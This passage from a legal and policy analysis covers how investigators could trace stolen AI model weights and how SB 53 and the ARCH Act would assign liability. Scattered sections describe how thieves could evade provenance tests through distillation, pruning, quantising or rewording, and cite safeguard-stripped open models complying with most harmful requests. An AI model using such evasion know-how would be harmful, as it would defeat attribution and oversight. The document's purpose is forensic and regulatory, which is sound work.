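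A thief could easily defeat this version by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which pairs the units twice, using two different sets of internal signals, and checks whether the pairings agree. A shuffle that preserves the model's answers should move both sets together and leave the result unchanged. The test still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 whichever one of its 32 layers they replaced with a newly trained one. On the 141 pairs of unrelated models, its results looked like chance. But it lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee against false matches, and no one can anticipate every way a thief might try to evade it.

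Later work has made such comparisons quicker. Bin Adil and Aamir's *modelDNA* (2026) compares a small sample of a model's weights, called a fingerprint, with the fingerprints of possible parents. In a test of 15 published models against eight candidates, it identified the correct parent in all 13 related pairs and made no false matches among the other 107. It also works on quantised copies. One quantised copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 for similarity to its original and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a method that also works on models that have been merged or pruned (had parts deleted), though investigators would have to run the model to use it.

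Matching the attackers' model to a company's model family may not show that they used a stolen copy. If the company had published one version of a model and lost another to thieves, both would share a base model, and the attackers might have used the published one. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of models and could detect differences in later training between models with a common base. Investigators would need that kind of detail to show that the attackers used the stolen version.

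None of these comparisons detects distillation. If the thief distilled the stolen model into a new one and then deleted the stolen files, the new model would have started from its own random weights, and Zhu and colleagues would count it as independent.

The tests also need both the original weights and the suspect ones. Researchers designed them mostly for owners who want to prove that somebody copied their model. In a suit over 60 deaths, the owner would be the defendant and would prefer that the tests find no match, so the families would probably need a court to order it to allow the comparison.

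### Questioning a suspect model

Sometimes investigators can use a suspect model but can't obtain its file, for example because a gang offers it as an online service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token. The tester then compares the suspect in the same way with control models, which are similar in purpose to the possible parent but are known not to be the suspect's ancestors. The suspect counts as derived from the possible parent only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with every control.

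In an invented example, a suspect model agrees with the stolen one on 900 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 600. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance. If the figures were 630 and 600, a gap of 30 or more would occur by chance about one time in six, so the test would not report a match. With several controls, the test requires stronger evidence, because more comparisons make a misleading result by chance more likely.

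Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. They first used it to pick a model's parent from a list. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the models that were derived from another. In the easier task, where the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as a plaintiff would, nearly all the reported matches were correct.

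The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. On the more varied of the two collections of models, fewer than 10 percent of reported matches were correct when four controls were chosen at random. Using more prompts also produced more false matches, because the test began to flag models that were similar but not derived from one another. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest LLaMA's 65 billion. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test, but a thief might well try to.

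*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives stronger evidence by using the developer's training records. Models predict passages from late in their training slightly better than passages from early in it. The tester measures how well the suspect model predicts each training passage, then checks whether it does better on passages that came later in the original order. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so a model with no connection to that training run could show this pattern only by chance.

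Researchers tested more than 40 models that other people had retrained from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability that a pattern linking the model to its original would be so strong by chance was about one in 100 million or less. Three of the Pythia models came closest to escaping detection, but their retraining had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. A thief who retrained a stolen model that heavily might therefore make it less useful.

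This test takes a lot of querying, from 100,000 tokens for the Pythia models to 5 million for the OLMo models. It also requires a record of the training order, which only the developer has and which it may not want to disclose. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

Similar answers alone are weaker evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own descendant. *DistDNA* (2026) warns that a false match is especially likely to do harm when the true source is missing from the list of candidates, and calls for supporting documents or a comparison of weights before anyone acts on a match. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that returns a list of possible parent models, with a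 stated confidence that the list includes all the true ones. If the list pointed to three companies, it would help the police, but victims' families would still have to work out which company to blame.

### Planted marks and the Miqu leak

A developer can prepare for a theft by planting a mark in the weights. *EverTracer* (2025) describes one method, in which the developer trains the model a little further on some chosen texts and later checks whether a suspect model assigns those texts unusually high probability. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) uses another method for comparison, in which the developer trains the model to give a secret reply. The developer then asks the suspect model eight questions and counts it as marked if at least one answer is the secret reply.

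If every customer's copy had a different mark, the mark could show whose copy had leaked. A court would then know whether to examine the company's choice of customers or the security of its own servers. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that quantising, retraining, merging or pruning a model can make current marks in its output undetectable. Software separate from the weights adds some marks as the model writes, and a thief can leave that software out.

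A marked model leaked on or about 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, people soon suspected that the model came from the French company Mistral. The listing gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

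Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* also reports his confirmation. In the statement VentureBeat quotes, Mensch mentions the watermark but does not say whether Mistral used it to recognise the file.

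Zhu and colleagues later checked part of Mensch's account by comparing Miqu's weights with those of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The match was far too strong to be chance, while Llama 3.1, a later Meta model of the same size, did not match Llama 2. This confirms that Miqu descends from Llama 2, but anyone could have retrained Llama 2. The evidence that Mistral did the retraining is mainly Mensch's word, which there is little reason to doubt because he was admitting something embarrassing.

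Mensch was unusually relaxed about the leak. VentureBeat reports that he apparently commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". If someone had used Miqu to kill people, Mistral's lawyers would surely have wanted to approve any statement first, and investigators might have had to work out where the model came from without the company's help.

### When only the attackers' notes remain

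Suppose the attackers destroyed their computer and the police found only printed instructions. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested two ways of tracing text to a model. The one that needs less computation looks for phrases that overlap with the developer's training data and checks whether they come disproportionately from late in training. It requires several hundred thousand tokens, or several novels' worth of text, which few attackers would leave behind.

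The other way needs much less text but more computing. The developer repeats the last part of training several times, with the same data in a different order each time. If the original model assigns the notes a higher probability than the repeat versions do, the notes probably came from the original. In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model and 640 tokens of text, a typical result would arise by chance about 1 time in 700. The results varied widely, though, and about a quarter would arise by chance at least 6 percent of the time. In experiments with much smaller models, the method stopped working once the thief had retrained the model on even 1 percent as many documents as the original training used.

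Repeating even the last 1 percent of a training run that cost $300 million would cost about $3 million each time. The method also assumes that the notes use the model's own words. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports an experiment in which rewording a model's answers without changing their meaning weakened another text-based test. An attacker who copied the steps into a notebook in his own words might leave nothing to test. The police would then have to rely on ordinary evidence, such as messages between the attackers, payments for the files or a confession.

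### What the attackers could have done without the theft

Suppose the families prove that the attackers used the stolen model. Suppose also that the attack had a 50 percent chance of success with that model and would have had a 40 percent chance with a free one. The theft added 10 percentage points, so it accounts for one-fifth of the expected harm:

(50 − 40) / 50 = 1/5.

If the attack killed 60 people, one-fifth of the deaths is 12. That figure is an average, so nobody could identify 12 particular people who died because of the theft. There is roughly a one in five chance that the attack would have failed without the theft and all 60 would have lived, and a four in five chance that all 60 would have died anyway.

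This could defeat a negligence suit. Courts usually ask whether the harm would probably have been avoided, and a 20 percent chance falls well short. With the stolen model's chance at 50 percent, the families would pass this test only if the free model's chance was below 25 percent. They would also have to show that reasonable security would have stopped the thief. If it had only an even chance of doing so, the chance that it would have saved the victims would fall to 10 percent.

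The families could reply that the attackers might never have tried without the stolen model. If there was only an even chance that they would have gone ahead with a free one, the attack's chance of success without the theft was 20 percent, not 40. The theft would then account for three-fifths of the harm, or 36 deaths, and the families would pass the test. Evidence about what the attackers had planned before they got the model could matter as much as any technical comparison.

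SB 53 is better read as counting all 60 deaths. Its test is whether the developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the deaths, and it contains no instruction to divide them by how much each cause contributed. Dividing them would put the attack below the act's catastrophic-risk threshold of more than 50 people. A separate exclusion, in AGORA's copy of the act, covers harm caused by a model together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute", which treats contribution as a yes-or-no matter.

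The exclusion for publicly available information also suggests that the legislature did not intend to subtract harm that a free model could have done. It would have been the obvious place to do so, but it does not apply when the only other source is another foundation model. A developer could still argue that its contribution was not material because the free model was almost as good, say 49 percent against 50. Depending on whether that argument succeeded, either none of the 60 deaths would count or all of them would.

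The separate entry for stolen weights is less clear, because it covers exfiltration that "results in" death or injury. A developer might argue that the theft did not result in deaths that would probably have happened anyway. Attributing only some of the deaths to the theft would not help the developer under this entry, since one death is enough.

A forecaster should subtract harm that would have happened anyway, because the forecast is meant to show what better security would prevent. If theft appeared to cause one expected death a year, but four-fifths of that harm would have happened anyway through free models, preventing every theft would save an expected 0.2 lives a year.

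### How quickly free models catch up

The comparison changes over time because free models keep improving, while the stolen copy improves only if the thief works on it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private and four to six on public ones. The private tests may be the better guide, since developers cannot train their models on the questions.

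Suppose, for simplicity, that free models match the stolen one after six months, and that an attacker's chance of success with a free model rises steadily from 10 to 50 percent over that time:

| Months from theft to attack | Chance with a free model | Share of harm due to the theft | Deaths out of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 48 |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 24 |
| 4.5 | 40% | 20% | 12 |
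| 6 | 50% | None | 0 |

On these figures, the attackers probably needed the stolen model only if they attacked within about two months of the theft. In the hypothetical case, the deaths came two years after the theft, so the developer could argue that better models were available to the attackers for free by then. SB 53 would still count all 60 deaths if the stolen model materially contributed to them.

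The gap could be longer for the models most worth stealing. A thief might take an unreleased model, which could be ahead of any model on the public charts. The makers of open models might also remove dangerous biology from their training data, so an open model could match the stolen one at programming but contain much less information about pathogens. An expert witness therefore could not rely on average test scores in a particular case, and would have to test the stolen model and the open models of the time on the tasks the attackers needed done.

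### A deadline that may never start

The difficulty of tracing a copy also weakens SB 53's reporting rule, which gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Suppose thieves copy a model, a group uses it in an attack, and the police later seize the group's computer and find a renamed and retrained version. If nobody compares that version with the original weights on the developer's servers, the developer may never learn that its model was involved, in which case the 15 days never start.

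The act does not define "discovering", and it does not expressly require a developer to search for stolen copies or help the police test a suspected copy. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but the act does not require them to promise to check suspect models on request.

The state could reduce the problem by collecting fingerprints in advance. The fingerprints Bin Adil and Aamir use are about 1.5 megabytes each, and an investigator can compare them without the full original weights. If every developer gave the Office of Emergency Services a fingerprint of each frontier model, the police could have a seized file checked without depending on a company that might later be sued. A fingerprint contains a sample of the real weights, so developers might object, but the sample is far too small to run as a model.

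## Whether stolen weights should count for more than openly released ones

If thieves steal a model and the developer later publishes the same weights, the two sets of files are identical, and no provenance test can show which one a group of attackers used. Yet under some rules, the developer would be liable for 60 deaths if the attackers used a stolen copy, but not if they downloaded the weights from the developer's own page.

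### The incentive to publish

Arnold warned Congress that if the law penalised exfiltration but left companies free to publish their weights, a company worried about lawsuits could publish them, since "what has been published openly can't be stolen". The law would then have led the company to make the model available to every gang, when the original risk was that one gang would steal it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that once people outside the company have a model's weights, there is a 1 percent chance each year that the model helps someone cause a $10 billion catastrophe. If the developer publishes the weights, the expected harm over ten years is $1 billion. If the developer keeps them private and there is a 10 percent chance that someone steals them at the start of that period, the expected harm is $100 million.

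| Over ten years | Weights kept private | Weights published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Expected damages if the developer pays only after a theft | $100 million | Nothing |
| Expected damages if it pays after a theft or a release | $100 million | $1 billion |

If the developer pays for harm only when the weights are stolen, publishing them saves it $100 million and costs the public an extra $900 million. The cost to the public could be higher, because far more people would have a published model than a stolen one.

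Arnold's strict-liability option covers openly published weights as well as exfiltrated systems, so a developer could not escape liability by publishing. One suggestion for softening it, a safe harbour for companies with good security, would give a careful developer less reason to publish, but a careless one might still find publishing cheaper than improving its security. Another, limiting liability to the largest developers, would protect small open-source projects, though the largest developers are also the ones most likely to have a model worth stealing. Replacing strict liability with only a duty to keep weights secure would let a developer end that duty by publishing. Arnold would have an agency update the duty over time, and the agency would need some power over publication to close that gap. Arnold also suggests that Congress support open-source work through secure, subsidised platforms,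 which might give researchers some of the benefits of publication without releasing the weights.

Publishing can also make a developer harder to sue, because a downloaded copy leaves no API logs. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability does not offset this advantage. Under negligence, a developer that chose the riskier form of release without a good reason is more likely to lose if the victims can identify the model.

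Few companies would publish their best model just to avoid lawsuits, since they make money by selling access to it. The incentive to publish matters more for an older model that no longer earns much but could still help someone do harm.

### An attack in year six

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would make a developer that publishes weights strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of the release. The bill's general rule, which probably covers stolen copies, has no time limit and does not require the harm to be foreseeable.

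Suppose two developers finish equally capable models in the same month. Thieves steal one model's weights, and the other developer publishes its model's weights. In the sixth year, a different group of attackers uses each model to kill 150 people, which is above the bill's threshold of 100 deaths.

The developer whose model was stolen would probably be liable. It could argue that its work was too remote in time from the deaths, but a six-year gap might not be long enough. The victims' families would have another six years to sue after discovering the injury, so they could sue almost 12 years after the theft.

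For the published model, the five-year period would already have ended. The families might rely on the general rule, which makes a developer liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model" and contains no exception for published ones. A court would hesitate to accept this, because the five-year limit would then have little effect. The families could reply that the five-year rule would still matter for models derived from the released one that fall outside the bill's definition of a frontier model, such as a single-purpose tool. But the Future of Life Institute's own summary describes the developer of a released model as strictly liable "for five years after release", which favours the developer. The families would most likely have to prove negligence, which the bill still allows.

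| Catastrophic harm | With a stolen copy | With a published copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreseeable, in year four | Strictly liable | Strictly liable |
| Unforeseeable, in year four | Strictly liable | Probably not strictly liable |
| Foreseeable, in year six | Strictly liable | Probably not strictly liable |

This does not mean the bill would generally encourage developers to publish. In the earlier example, a developer that published the weights would face five years of strict liability, or $500 million in expected damages, compared with $100 million if it kept them private. Publishing would be cheaper only if the chance of theft were above 50 percent.

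The incentive changes once a developer knows that thieves have its model. It faces the full $1 billion in expected damages over ten years if it keeps its own copy private. Publishing the model might reduce that to $500 million, because after five years victims would have great difficulty showing that the attackers used the stolen copy rather than a downloaded one. This assumes that publication adds no danger, and the saving would disappear if it doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The developer might still judge that the thieves were the people most likely to misuse the model and that publishing would add little danger.

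A time limit on counting harm against the developer seems as justified for stolen models as for published ones. The limit makes sense because newer free models eventually match an old one, whether it was published or stolen. The drafters could set the same period for both, which would also remove a robbed developer's incentive to publish the model to get the time limit.

### Unreleased weights and approved testers

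SB 53 treats theft and release differently both before and after any harm. Large developers must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights", according to AGORA's copy of the act. The limit is sensible because a company cannot secure weights that anyone can download. The requirement also covers models that customers can use only through an API, because "unreleased" describes the weights, which are still private.

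SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists deployment alongside storage, and publishing weights counts as deployment. The act therefore still applies to a developer that publishes a frontier model. The developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release, and a large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. If thieves take a model before launch, the public gets no such report.

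After an attack, stolen weights can count for more than openly released ones. If a stolen copy helps someone kill three people, the developer must report the incident, because exfiltration led to the deaths. If the killer downloaded a published copy, there was no exfiltration, and three deaths are too few to count as a catastrophic risk, so the developer usually has nothing to report. If the model helped someone make a nerve agent that killed 60 people, the developer would probably have to report the attack whether the weights were stolen or published.

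The act's entry on exfiltration also covers unauthorised "modification" of weights. The legislature was probably thinking of intruders who tamper with a developer's own files, but the wording could make the three deaths reportable even if the killer used a downloaded copy. If the developer's licence forbade users to remove the model's safeguards, a killer who retrained the model to stop it refusing requests would have modified the weights without authorisation.

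A leak by an approved tester falls between theft and open release, because the developer chose to share the weights but not to publish them. Under SB 53, sharing a model does not count as deployment if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate it. Suppose a developer sends its newest model to an outside laboratory for biological testing, and a staff member there posts the weights online. The developer has not deployed the model, so it does not yet owe a transparency report, and the public could get the weights before any account of their dangers.

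The act then treats the leak much like a theft. The developer had not released the weights, so if it is a large developer, its security plan should have covered the laboratory. If the leaked copy kills someone, the developer will probably have to report it. California could also connect the leak to the developer's own activity without relying on the word "storage", because testing a model is part of developing it.

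Had SB 53 applied to the LLaMA leak, the exclusion would have helped Meta if the company could show that it shared the model mainly so researchers could evaluate it rather than build on it.

Under the ARCH Act, the same developer might argue the opposite, that it had released the model to the laboratory. The bill does not define "release". If lending the weights to a tester counts, the five-year period would begin on the day the laboratory received them. The victims would answer that this part of the bill is about open releases, and that a confidential loan to one laboratory is not an open release.

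### Why a release might deserve gentler treatment

Openly releasing a model benefits the public in ways that theft does not. As Casper and colleagues note, DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts more than 140,000 models derived from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. Businesses can run such models without showing their data to the original developer or depending on a few large companies. The public could lose these benefits under strict liability for published models, but it would lose much less under strict liability for stolen ones.

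AI Frontiers adds that uncertain liability already favours companies that keep their weights private, because they can control how people use their models, which even a responsible company cannot do after publishing its weights.

A developer can also examine a model before deciding to release it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss, tried to make it as dangerous as possible by retraining it on biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges. The retrained model did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's private models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading private model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Such a small gap is concerning, but open models from DeepSeek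 and Moonshot did about as well, so the release probably added little to what an attacker could already download.

Thieves would prefer the most capable model, perhaps one that its developer had decided not to publish after alarming tests. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. In a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, the version that Moonshot hosted completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, while the most capable American systems completed 28.5. Someone who stole one of those American models would gain much more than someone who downloaded Kimi K3. A forecaster could therefore reasonably treat the average stolen copy as more dangerous than the average published one. But that difference comes from what the models can do, so it does not justify treating a stolen file differently from an identical published one.

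### Why it might not

Victims suffer the same harm whether the attackers stole the model or got it lawfully. The developer also loses the same control over the model in both cases. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic switched off two Claude models for every customer in the world in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department required a licence to export them to foreigners. Anthropic could not have switched off a stolen or published copy.

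Because a release is a considered choice, it can also be a reason to hold the developer more responsible than it would be for a theft. People usually bear more responsibility for what they do on purpose than for what a burglar does to them, and a developer that publishes its weights knows that some criminals will be able to download them.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that liability should not depend on openness. In his account, the assumption that open-source developers are immune from liability comes from charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from being sued for the harm they did. A gift of code may benefit society greatly, but in his view the ordinary reasons for requiring care still apply. In a separate article, Choi compares donated code to donated food. At common law, a donor's generosity made no difference to liability for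 tainted food, although legislatures have since given donors some protection. Choi's argument supports negligence more than strict liability, because a developer that took due care before publishing would meet the standard he describes.

Existing law may be stricter about some releases than about thefts. Product liability cannot cover a stolen model, but Ramakrishnan thinks it might cover a model that a company published for commercial advantage, for example to make a complement to its own product cheap and widely available.

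Published models also have a much longer record of misuse than stolen ones, partly because so few thefts are known. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, describes a test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from using the internet. The organisation tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 of their responses to harmful requests. Two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests, though this is a small sample and compliant answers are not always useful. Private models were not consistently safer than open-weight models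 with intact safeguards, so the main danger of publication is that people can remove the safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 real AI-assisted plots or attacks, linked to over 70 deaths. The article does not say how many involved open-weight models, so we cannot tell from these deaths how much harm publication has done.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the risk from the largest published models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because few others can run or retrain models that size. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But as *Guardrails Under Test* points out, one well-equipped group could remove the safeguards and offer the model online to anyone with an account. A thief could do the same with a stolen model.

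Negligence law could take account of the benefits of releasing weights without excusing every release. AI Frontiers suggests that, if necessary, governments could require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations and document "a considered release decision" that accounts for foreseeable risks. A jury could then examine that decision much as it would examine a company's security after a theft. A developer would have trouble defending a release if tests had shown that the model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and even more trouble if its records showed that it had published the weights to avoid liability for a theft.
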